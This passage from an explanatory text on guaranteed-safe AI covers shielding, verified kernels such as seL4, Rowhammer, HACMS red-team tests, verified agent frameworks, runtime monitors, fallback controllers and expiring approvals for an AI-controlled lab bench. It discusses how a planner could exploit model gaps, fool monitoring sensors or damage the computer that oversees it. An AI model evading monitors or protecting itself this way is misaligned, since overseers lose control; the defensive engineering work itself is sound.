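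Enclosing the bench also traps heat, as it did for Bell. In a sealed, perfectly insulated box holding a cubic meter of air, 200 watts of equipment would warm the air by one degree about every six seconds. Real walls lose heat, so the air would warm much more slowly, but the box will still need ventilation or cooling, which means more openings. An enclosure that solves the radio problem can easily break the rule about reagents A and B.

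### Testing, and testing again

NSA requires an acceptance test when a contractor finishes a shielded enclosure. Where possible, testers put a transmitter inside and a receiver outside. They measure attenuation of low-frequency magnetic and electric fields from 1 kHz up and of radio waves at 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz. They must check the entire door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach, and take at least one reading for every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The lowest attenuation reading counts as the result for the whole room. A proof should use the same rule, since a signal can escape through a single gap.

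Testing at only four radio frequencies can miss leaks, because a narrow slot can leak much more at one frequency than at another. NSA reserves the right to ask for tests at other frequencies. UFGS, a guide specification for US military construction, also recommends sweeping continuously along the seams, though it warns that this is expensive. It calls for testing after workers have installed power, telephone and signal lines, because each cable creates another opening.

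NSA 94-106 requires the contractor to supply an enclosure that, if properly maintained, will keep its performance for at least five years without anyone retightening its bolts. The laboratory cannot tell from this requirement whether the door seal is sound on a given day. If an enclosure develops a leak once in five years on average and nobody notices until the next test, yearly tests would leave it faulty about 10% of the time, because each leak would last six months on average. Weekly tests would reduce this to about 0.2%. To reach one in 10,000, the failure rate used for the bench's restrictions in the earlier calculation, the laboratory would have to test about every nine hours.

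A laboratory can't repeat the full acceptance test before each plan, but it could run a shorter one. MIRI suggests that inspectors switch on a noise source inside an enclosure and measure what gets out. The laboratory could do this with a small transmitter and a few receivers left in place, and an interlock could keep the bench unpowered unless the check passes. The check would catch a worn seal or a door left ajar if the leak appears at the frequencies and positions the receivers cover. A full test is still necessary after anyone drills a hole, moves the enclosure or adds a cable.

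## Hardware and software that behave as their specification says

Even with metal walls and power filters, the computer inside the enclosure can still cause trouble. The planner, the verifier and the controller are programs, and each needs a processor, memory, an operating system and connections to other devices. The verifier's approval and the approved plan are both stored as electric charges in memory chips. If something alters those charges between the check and the arm's first move, the arm could carry out a plan that the verifier did not approve.

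If the planner shares a machine with the other two programs, it is a likely cause of their failures. It could overwrite their memory, use up the processor time that the controller needs to stop the arm, or overheat the chip. Engineers don't expect to verify the planner, so they have to keep it from affecting the two much smaller programs. On an ordinary computer, the kernel does this. It is the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, so a single fault in it can undo every other protection.

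### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal kernel that leaves device drivers and file systems to run outside it as ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification allows.

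They described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed version that includes the data structures, and the C code. They then proved that every step at a lower level matches a step that the level above permits. This is the step condition again, with the C code in place of the site and the specification in place of the world model. The proof allows the programs running on the kernel to do anything, so it covers buggy and malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or acts on a malformed request.

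The verified part of the seL4 kernel came to 7,500 lines of C, and the proof to 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, compares the proof to a stack of paper half a meter high. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how much effort the verification took.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
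| Proving the C code correct | 20.5 |
| Proving that the kernel enforces its security rules | 4.1 |
| Checking the compiled program against the C code | 2 |

About nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to take about eight person-years, including the proof. Before verification began in earnest, people using the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144, many of which were typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

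Changing the code takes a lot of work. When the team added interrupts and a fuller system of memory protection, writing the new features took several months, and re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. A laboratory that relies on a verified kernel therefore has a strong reason to leave the software unchanged for as long as it can.

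### What the proof assumes

The kernel's developers publish their assumptions. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | Later work |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program, so the proof no longer needs this |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Still an assumption, though the team once verified the design of an earlier version |
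| A few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, including the handling of caches | Still an assumption |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, inside its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it | Still an assumption |
| No device that writes directly to memory misbehaves | Still an assumption, unless someone verifies the device's driver |
| Secrets do not leak through channels missing from the hardware model, such as timing | Known to be false, and the subject of continuing research |

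The last assumption matters only for the proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets, while the others affect whether the kernel works at all.

Checking the compiled program removes the risk of a faulty compiler and, as the blog microkerneldude explains, the risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers understood the C language differently. Checking seL4 this way revealed no real compiler faults, but it did reveal a few small differences in how the two groups understood C, all harmless.

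The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. The foundation promotes the kernel, so readers might discount the first claim a little, but the second goes against the foundation's interest. Together, these claims suggest that anyone estimating the chance of failure should spend almost no time on the 200,000 lines of proof and most of it on the table above.

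More work can shrink some of the entries, but it can't eliminate the hardware entry, because a proof needs some starting description of the machine. The foundation concedes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can make the kernel violate its specification.

### Memory cells that disturb their neighbors

Rowhammer, an effect that researchers described publicly in 2014, is worse for a proof than cosmic rays, which strike at random, because it depends on what the software does. The main memory of most computers stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in closely packed rows and leak, so the memory refreshes each row many times a second. Using one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If a program uses the same row often enough between two refreshes, a capacitor in a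 neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit changes.

The seL4 team proved that its kernel enforces a property called integrity. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the developers' account of the kernel's use in aircraft, explains that integrity prevents a program from modifying data unless the system's rules allow it. The theorem is true in the model, where writing to one address changes only that address and reading changes nothing. On a chip that suffers from Rowhammer, a program can stay within its own memory, make only permitted requests, and still change a bit that belongs to another program. The kernel code is still correct, but the theorem no longer applies because the hardware has done something the model rules out.

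A laboratory can estimate the rate of random bit flips from cosmic rays by counting them over a year. A count of Rowhammer flips under ordinary software would be a poor guide to the rate under a planner's programs. Repeated access to the same memory causes Rowhammer flips, and a planner may choose fast programs, which often access memory this way.

Several remedies offer partial protection. Refreshing the memory more often leaves less time for the disturbance to build up, but uses more power and slows the memory somewhat. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, typically enough to repair one flipped bit in each word and detect two, so it fails when more flips land in the same word. Leaving empty rows between two programs' data helps if the disturbance doesn't reach past them.

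Giving the verifier and the controller their own memory chips is a cleaner restriction, because the planner's memory then has no rows next to theirs. A small controller may not need capacitor memory, because many microcontrollers (simple computers on a single chip) hold each bit in a loop of transistors. The laboratory can also recompute a checksum of the approved plan before each step, which would catch most accidental changes.

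Using separate machines also helps with devices that write directly to memory. An accelerator that runs a neural network usually does this, and the seL4 proof assumes that such devices are absent or harmless. Some processors have a unit that limits which addresses a device can reach, but the proof then depends on that unit. The bench could instead run the planner on one machine and send plans to another over a slow cable that carries nothing else.

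### Timing

A kernel can return the right answer too late. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the seL4 verification does not model time, so it supports no claims about timing. In 2014, Klein and colleagues described their first analysis of how long the kernel, which they had already proved correct, could take to respond to an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work. The worst case was around one second, in which a robot arm moving at 0.2 meters per second travels 20 centimeters.

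The researchers redesigned parts of the kernel and reduced the guaranteed worst-case delay to 481 microseconds, in which the arm moves about a tenth of a millimeter. The longest delay they observed on the test board was 95 microseconds. They attribute most of the gap to overestimation in the analysis, but a proof has to use the larger figure.

Simplifying the processor makes its worst-case timing easier to analyze. Processors guess which instructions will come next and keep recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory, so the same instruction can take very different amounts of time on different occasions. Klein and colleagues switched off the guessing because the manufacturer had documented it poorly and it made the worst case longer. They could also lock three quarters of one cache, which made it behave like the simple cache in their model and barely changed the kernel's observed running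 time. For many instructions, the manual gave only a range of times, so they had to assume the slowest.

They measured some of the costs of verification.

| Measure | Verified seL4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a short message between two programs | 227 processor cycles | 188 for the team's fastest unverified version |
| Guaranteed worst delay for an interrupt | 481 microseconds | About 60 if the team dropped the requirement to verify the kernel |

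The first delay is only 39 cycles, less than a tenth of a microsecond on the test board. The second is half a millisecond, because shortening it would require more points at which an interrupt can break into the kernel's work, and each of these makes the proof harder. A bench controller that sends ten commands a second doesn't need a response nearly that fast.

The delays can also carry information. If one program fills the cache, the next runs more slowly and can infer something about the first from its own speed. Time protection is a set of operating-system measures against this, analogous to memory protection. The kernel clears or divides up the hardware that programs share, and it hides how long the clearing took. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an experimental version of seL4 in which each program has its own copy of the kernel, and the protective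 steps happen whenever the processor switches between copies.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* claims that a proof is possible without modeling every detail of the hardware, provided the hardware honors a contract about what software can reset or divide. A 2023 paper builds on the existing seL4 proofs, which rely on a scheduler that gives each group of programs a fixed slice of time in strict rotation. Neither paper is a finished guarantee for the computers people buy, because the protection depends on the manufacturer keeping the contract.

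Strict rotation can delay the controller's response. If the planner gets 90 milliseconds out of every 100 and the controller gets 10, a sensor warning may wait 90 milliseconds for the controller's turn, and the arm moves 18 millimeters in the meantime. Running the controller on a separate processor avoids this delay. For years, makers of avionics and medical implants used a dedicated microcontroller for each critical job, until the number of functions grew and they wanted to combine them on fewer processors.

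### Proving the hardware from the physics up

When a verified kernel runs on an unverified chip, the largest remaining assumption is that the chip works as specified. Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant devices would need hardware that is itself proven correct, starting from the physics. Such a proof would begin with a single logic gate and show that, for any input in the permitted range, its output settles on the correct side of a threshold voltage within a set time. Further proofs would cover adders and registers built from these gates, and then a processor built from those parts, showing that it carries out its instructions as documented. The kernel's assumption about the hardware would then become a theorem, which would rest on assumptions about voltage, temperature and manufacturing.

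The error rate would depend heavily on those assumptions. Suppose a gate works as long as random noise stays below 500 millivolts, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 millivolts. Each operation then has about an 8 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of error. A chip with a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, performs 10²² operations in a little under three hours, so the expected number of errors in that time is about 0.08. If the standard deviation grows by a tenth, to 55 millivolts, the expected number of errors rises to about 500. If it shrinks by a fifth, to 40 millivolts, errors almost never happen.

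Real interference doesn't follow a bell curve, and most gate errors would have no effect on the result. But the error rate does rise steeply as physical conditions worsen, so a proof about a chip is worth little without shielding, a steady power supply and a temperature limit. Modest improvements in these conditions can greatly reduce errors, which is why existing chips work extremely well without any proof. Nobody has yet shown that the gates' physical model omits nothing important. For instance, a model that treated memory cells as separate omitted Rowhammer.

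### A test by hired attackers

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether verified software would protect real vehicles. It tried the methods first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers would have all the source code and design documents but no physical access, and everyone would assume that the hardware was correct.

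DARPA hired professional attackers to test each vehicle before the work began and at the end of each of three 18-month phases. In the first test, they had six weeks and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They gained enough control of the original helicopter that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

The researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the vehicle would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually act on every valid message that reached it, though jamming could still stop messages from arriving. After 16 months, the new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of the original functions. The attackers again had six weeks, and this time they failed to break in.

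Later versions ran seL4 on the computer that handled communication and navigation. The critical programs ran in one compartment, and the camera's unverified software ran on a standard Linux system in another. The designers assumed an attacker would eventually control the camera's compartment, so the test gave the attackers full control of it from the start. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard during an attack. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, some subsystems were compromised, but the flight stayed safe and the pilot never touched the controls.

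Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the attackers could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any of the later tests. The attackers' own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the program with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Both accounts can be true because a vulnerability need not let anyone take over a vehicle in flight. The result is still impressive, because the attackers knew the design in detail and the comparison with the original vehicles was direct. But we can't calculate another team's chance of success from one skilled team's six weeks of failure.

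The test also left out the threats that matter most for the bench: hardware faults, physical access, and valid commands with bad effects. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider seemingly benign commands that make a drone fail. The Tyler operator's keystrokes were commands of this kind. A vehicle that accepts only authenticated messages will still carry out a harmful one from an authorized sender, such as the planner in a laboratory.

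### Proving the software around an AI

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the framework through which an AI agent acts, but not the model itself. The framework is the ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with no contents that can return any action of the permitted types. Whatever it returns, the framework must either reject the action or produce an effect that the policy allows.

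The theorem has two premises. First, an abstract specification of the framework emits only permitted effects for every possible sequence of actions. Second, each step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the specification in a way that preserves the policy. By induction, every effect in the detailed model is permitted, however capable the AI is and whatever it is trying to do.

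They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a set folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The verification tool checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. They then compiled the result to Python and gave it a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

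The guarantee covers only the detailed model, which leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware behavior. It does not cover faults in the Python runtime, the operating system or the sandbox. The theorem also assumes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. They recommend a sandbox to deal with what the theorem leaves out, but engineers usually test and audit sandboxes without proving anything about them. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had thought were closed were not. OpenAI did so that August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

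Moon and Varshney argue that their remaining assumption does not weaken as AI improves, because it concerns fixed code rather than a model's good behavior. They are right that AI progress does not create gaps in fixed code, but a more capable AI is more likely to find any gap that already exists.

They also report a failure when they used language models to write the specifications. In one version of the experiment, the template they supplied had no suitable place for an agent's sensitive effects. The language model left the field empty, so the safety condition applied to nothing. The proof still succeeded, and all three of their quality checks passed. They propose also checking that every safety condition applies to something that can happen.

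The narrower the interface, the stronger the result. A framework that lets an agent run any command gains almost nothing, because the policy then permits nearly everything. The bench's three commands (move, dispense and wait) would suit the method well, and a proof could show that no approved sequence overfills a well. But effect exclusivity on a bench would also have to cover physical effects. The verified event for a move would record which well the arm went to, but not the shaking of the frame.

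## Keeping the site within the model and checking that it stays there

Verified software can limit which commands reach the arm, but it cannot keep a technician's hand out of the way or stop a bolt from working loose over a month. Factories, railways and taxi companies have handled such problems by choosing or arranging a site so that a simple model of it is true, then checking that it stays true.

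### Fenced cells and platform doors

An industrial robot that shares a floor with people needs a model of what people do, which is very hard to write. If a fence keeps everyone out, the model can consist of just the arm, its load and the fixed objects within reach. The environment assumption is then that nobody is inside the fence while the arm has power.

The current rules for such cells are in ISO 10218-2:2025, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The standard has separate requirements for the safeguarded space, which is protected by guards or sensing equipment, and for limiting the robot's motion to a restricted space inside it. The trade magazine ISHN calls fencing the primary safeguard and describes gate switches that cut the power when someone opens the gate.

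A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, can replace part of a fence, but it has to be far enough away for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. If the robot takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.8 meters in that time. The safe distance depends on the robot's stopping time, which grows with its speed and load.

Fences also create a hazard. In a case presented by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned a worker against the guardrail. The standard therefore requires measures to prevent people from being trapped inside, and it sets requirements for restarting after a stop. A common solution is a reset button outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole interior.

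The laboratory's bench could use many of these rules, since ISO does not count laboratory automation among the medical uses it excludes. However, the standard does not cover hazards from processing materials or handling dangerous loads such as acids. It would help keep hands away from the arm but would not address contact between reagents A and B.

A more basic limit is that the standard covers only intended use and misuse that the integrator, the firm that assembles the cell, can reasonably foresee. That is enough when a person programs the robot and it repeats the same cycle for months. But a planner that searches for a fast new motion for every job can produce motions that nobody intended or foresaw.

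The rules on muting, the automatic and temporary suspension of a safeguard, show how this might matter. Factories mute a light curtain so that a pallet can pass through without stopping the robot. If the planner also controls the conveyor, it controls when pallets arrive and therefore when the curtain stops protecting people. The 2025 edition does respond to some newer risks. It sets out many more safety functions than the previous edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, and the companion part on the robots themselves now has cybersecurity requirements, according to The Robot Report.

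Driverless metros apply the same idea to a railway. In Copenhagen's underground stations, a glass wall separates the platform from the track, and its doors open only when a train has stopped behind them. The control system can then treat the track as empty except for other trains, so it needs little more than each train's position, speed and braking distance. Nuremberg's driverless lines instead use sensors that detect a person or object on the track at stations. The wall keeps people and objects off the track, while the sensors only make the train brake once something is there. A train arriving at 40 kilometers per hour and braking at one meter per second squared needs about 62 meters to stop, so it could not stop in time for somebody who fell 20 meters in front of it.

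### Roads where an automated car may drive

Makers of automated vehicles cannot fence off a city, so they limit the conditions in which the vehicles drive themselves. An operational design domain is the stated set of those conditions, such as driving on certain mapped streets, below a certain speed and without snow. The operator leaves the streets as they are and keeps the vehicle away from conditions that its model handles badly.

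The edge of a domain, unlike a fence, can move, as when fog arrives while a car is on the road. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a vehicle validated under particular conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold. It also has to work out what a change means for safety. Knowing that collisions are more common in poor visibility isn't enough to determine how much a particular car with a particular camera should slow down.

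In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, the car must meet a full rulebook inside its domain and a smaller core of safety rules outside it. A backup system takes over outside the domain, using a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. Monitors check the assumptions during the drive and are meant to bring in the backup before the car leaves the domain.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by company employees, compares crash rates over all of Waymo's driverless miles up to the end of January 2025 with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. The Waymo crashes come from reports that federal regulators require. The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured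 someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

The comparison is careful, and small errors in the human benchmark could not explain an effect this large. But the distance driven is too short to conclude much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would probably have had at most one over that distance.

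Waymo's driving record is much weaker evidence about an adversarial planner. It consists of trips planned by software that Waymo built to drive cautiously, and nothing rewarded that software for finding effects its designers had missed. An operational design domain limits where and when the car drives but leaves open most of what it does there. A planner with some other aim could stay on permitted streets at permitted speeds and still brake so that the driver behind swerves into a cyclist. Millions of ordinary miles would contain few or no examples of this. Even in ordinary driving, a kind of failure that never occurred in 56.7 million miles could still happen as often as once every 19 million miles, the upper bound at 95% confidence.

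### Safety factors and an empty five meters

Arranging a site usually means choosing numbers, such as the distance to a fence or the thickness of a beam. Holtman uses his example of a bridge with a safety factor of 3 to ask where such numbers come from. Past records are only a limited guide to the storms and traffic of the coming decades, and neither analysis nor many simulation runs can determine exactly when the deck will start to sway dangerously.

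With a safety factor of 3, the real force can be three times the simulated one before the steel reaches its limit. The designer needn't know why the forces differ, so the method helps against omissions from the model, but only up to a certain size. In the earlier calculation for the bench's frame, a series of well-timed pushes could cause 25 times the displacement of a steady push, and a factor of 3 would not absorb that. An AI could search for the most damaging rhythm of pushes, which is not a risk with the wind and traffic on a bridge.

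Holtman applies the same thinking to his hypothetical car factory. The agent's computer is in a separate building, at the end of long and mostly underground cables, because the safety proofs assume that nothing can damage the computer. The agent controls mobile robots by radio and could in principle drive one into the building. The builders therefore leave 5 meters of mostly empty space around the computer and monitor it with sensors on the computer's surface. Anything new that enters the space sets off an alarm for human responders and reduces the agent's reward.

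Holtman caps the reward for producing cars, based on twice the expected production rate, and makes the penalty large enough to cancel the most the agent could gain. With an enormous penalty, the agent might divert the whole factory to guarding its computer against earthquakes and burglars. He also suggests placing a decoy button in the factory, surrounded by the same sensors. Pressing it shuts the system down, and the agent earns a high reward if it does so undetected. An agent that learned to fool the sensors would then have a reason to reveal this by pressing the button.

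Holtman acknowledges that choosing the 5 meters is the same kind of problem as choosing the 3. He describes how engineering professions develop safety cultures, with shared written and unwritten rules for decisions that statistics alone cannot settle. He also says that some of the numbers rest partly on "expert gut feeling". For the factory, a simple check is to divide the 5 meters by the robot's speed. At 1 meter per second, the robot crosses the zone in five seconds, which is enough time for an automatic door to respond but hardly enough for a guard.

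The penalty also deters the agent only if the agent correctly predicts incurring it. Holtman imagines a robot that the agent has painted with pink polka dots. The agent has no data on how the sensors respond to such a robot, and its learning system wrongly estimates a 0.027% chance per time step that they will detect it. The agent sends the robot in and the sensors detect it, but the agent doesn't correct its estimate fast enough to keep the robot from wrecking the computer. Holtman considers this unlikely and thinks simulations could measure the risk. He is more worried about a change to the production line that the agent expects to be harmless but that makes the factory explode 20 minutes later.

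A doorway too narrow for the robots would work regardless of what the agent predicted. Holtman mentions adding strong physical barriers, and these seem a better use of money. The reward penalty is then a second layer for cases the barriers miss.

### Runtime monitors

A site that matches its model at first may stop matching it over time. A runtime monitor can check for this by comparing observations with the model's predictions while the system is working. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. No one has proved a limit on the error this simplification introduces, but a monitor could compare the ball's real flight with the predicted one and switch to a backup controller if they diverged.

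On the bench, the plate could sit on a balance. The world model allows each 50-microliter stroke to deliver between 47 and 53 microliters. If the pump drifts to 56, each stroke is 3 milligrams heavier than the model permits. The monitor might miss this after one stroke, but after four the plate is 12 milligrams too heavy, and a monitor with a 10-milligram threshold stops the run. The approved plan gives each well at most three strokes, so even at 56 microliters per stroke, no well receives more than 168 microliters, which is below its limit of 200.

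A lower threshold would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms. Suppose the balance's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams, and the monitor takes ten independent readings a second. A threshold of 6 milligrams would cause a false alarm about every 37 seconds, and one of 10 milligrams about every two days. Averaging 100 readings cuts the random error to a tenth, but the monitor then needs ten seconds to respond.

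*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor so strict that nothing passes without a warning is safe but performs badly. A moderately strict monitor can also fail, because people get used to alarms. If real faults occur in one run in 10,000 and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of good runs, staff will see about 100 false alarms for every real one. In Chicago, nobody recognized for a long time that the Therac-20's blown fuses were also warnings.

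Monitors can only use what the sensors measure, and the measurement has to arrive before the harm does.

| Omitted or changed effect | Sensor that could detect it | Does the warning come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump delivers too much | Balance under the plate | Yes, before a well overfills |
| Frame sways | Accelerometer on the frame | Yes, if the arm stops before anything spills |
| Reagent B splashes into a warm well of A | Balance under the plate | No, because the reagents have already met |
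| Freezer on the shared line loses power | None on the bench | No |

The balance would also fail to detect a pump connected to the wrong bottle, because 50 milligrams of A weigh the same as 50 milligrams of B.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a verifier can prove some properties that a monitor cannot check during operation. For example, the verifier can show that no permitted plan overfills a well, but a monitor can confirm only that the current run hasn't overfilled one so far.

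The monitor can also share the world model's mistakes. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a predictive model serves as the safety checker, a wrong but confident prediction can make an unsafe action look certified. A monitor that relies on the bench's world model will classify snapping the arm back as safe, because the model does not include a frame that can shake. A fixed limit on the accelerometer's reading does not depend on the model's predictions, but it does require someone to have thought of mounting an accelerometer.

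The earlier risk bound counted every failed assumption as harm. A monitor allows a lower figure for failures that it detects in time, but the rest still count as harm. If it caught nine in ten failures of the five restrictions in time, the restrictions' contribution to the bound would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Fallback controllers

When the monitor finds a mismatch, a fallback has to take over, usually through an arrangement called a simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be an unverified neural network, normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler fallback controller if the machine gets too close to a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed maneuver to roll and pull up.

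In the original simplex design, engineers verify the fallback controller in advance, which is difficult for machines whose behavior isn't close to linear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation, so neither the main controller nor the fallback needs to be correct.

At every step, the primary controller proposes one command. The fallback controller then writes a short sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state the machine can stay in indefinitely. On the bench, this might be "dispense into well 7, stop the arm, close the pumps, keep cooling". A decision module simulates the sequence in the model, allowing for disturbances. If every simulated state is safe, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command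 from the last stored sequence.

The module therefore checks only that the machine can still recover after the proposed command. It does not evaluate the primary controller's longer plan. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this to answer the objection that proofs can cover only short periods. The verifier needs to look only a couple of steps ahead to confirm that the fallback could still take over.

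Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. By induction, the module always holds a safe sequence, because it replaces the sequence only with another safe one, and using up the first command of a safe sequence leaves a safe remainder. This holds whatever the two controllers output. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the other controller and the decision module do their jobs perfectly.

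The design was tested on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a large circle and fly towards its center. The fallback controller was a neural network designed for collision avoidance between two aircraft. The required separation was 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural network alone | Closest approach with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
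| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The design made flying more efficient only in the case with four aircraft. There, the network alone was safe but pushed the aircraft far off course, while the black-box version intervened only as much as the limit required. In the case with 15 aircraft, the module let two come within half a foot of the 1,500-foot limit. That limit is three times the 500 feet that counts as a near collision, so it contains a safety factor like the bridge's.

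Mehmood and colleagues say the decision module's calculations assume an accurate model of the machine. They don't consider this a heavy burden because conventional control theory needs one too. In the aircraft tests, the checks used the same model that represented the aircraft being flown, so the tests didn't show what happens when the model and the aircraft differ. They also simulated robots with small random disturbances and timed the check of every possible path. For seven robots it took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, so allowing for known errors takes little computing time, at least for simple machines. The check would still miss any effect that nobody had listed as a disturbance.

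### Systems that nobody can simply switch off

The simplest fallback is to cut the power. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would be dangerous for a self-driving car in traffic, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car might steer to the side of the road, a drone might fly to the nearest emergency landing place, and a group of fast aircraft might fly in non-intersecting circles until people can intervene.

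A fallback can easily depend on something the model lacks, as the circling aircraft show. The theorem requires a final condition that stays safe forever. Circling meets this requirement in the simulation, which describes each aircraft with 16 variables but leaves out remaining fuel.

Cutting the power could also be dangerous at the bench. Keeping reagents A and B together in a plate cooled to 5 degrees complies with the specification. But suppose the monitor finds a fault and shuts everything down in a room at 20 degrees. If the temperature difference between the plate and the room falls to about 37% of its value every hour, the plate passes 15 degrees after about 66 minutes, violating the specification. The fallback has to stop the arm and the pumps but keep the cooler running, on a battery if necessary. By the recoverability test, the controller shouldn't bring A and B together unless the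 backup cooling can last until somebody empties the plate.

Holtman gives his factory's computer and the safety-critical sensors and actuators enough emergency power to finish a safe shutdown. He notes that this is difficult when the agent redesigns the equipment, because someone has to keep the shutdown procedure up to date.

### Approvals that expire

A monitor triggers the fallback only if it detects a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest time-limited approval, under which the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode at the end of each period unless the verifier has approved it again. This limits how long drift that no sensor measures can build up, provided that someone inspects the site before each renewal.

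Shorter periods are easier to verify because the system can reach fewer states. But the next approval has to be ready sooner, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the right balance depends on the context. On the bench, the verifier could avoid a pause by working on the next plan while the current one is running, but it would have to start from every state that the current plan might end in. After three strokes, a well might contain anything from 141 to 159 microliters. If the next plan adds 40 more, with the same 6% error, the total might reach 201.4, and the verifier has to reject it. If the bench pauses and a technician measures 150 microliters, to within 2, the total can be at most 194.4 and the plan passes. Pausing to measure therefore takes time but can recover some of the capacity lost to uncertainty.

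The expiry also needs to be enforced by something the planner cannot influence. A separate clock that triggers the fallback unless it receives a fresh approval would be better than a timer in the planner's own software. Dalrymple and colleagues list provably time-limited AI hardware among the nearer-term goals for verification.

### Random inspections

Renewal is a good time to check what no sensor measures, such as whether traces of B have got into wells that should contain only A. Chemical analysis can find them, but it uses up the liquid, so the laboratory can test only a sample.

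The rule is the one that MIRI's inspectors would use for racks. With a fraction p of the items faulty and n random checks, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a 95% chance of finding at least one fault requires 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05. The laboratory therefore needs 299 checks, or a little over three 96-well plates. For other small values of p, the number of checks is roughly 3/p, so a fault in one well in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks.

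The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many wells the laboratory fills, provided that the total is large. If there are only 1,000 wells and ten are faulty, 299 checks without repeats do slightly better, with about a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty well. This holds even if the faulty wells are all next to the open vial, as long as the wells to check are chosen at random. Testing the first 299 wells of the day could miss a fault that develops in the afternoon.

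If the analysis misses half of the faulty wells it tests, 299 checks give only a 78% chance of detecting a fault in 1% of the wells, and the laboratory needs 598 to get back to 95%. A clean result means that a fault in 1% or more of the wells would probably have shown up, not that the bench is 95% likely to be sound.

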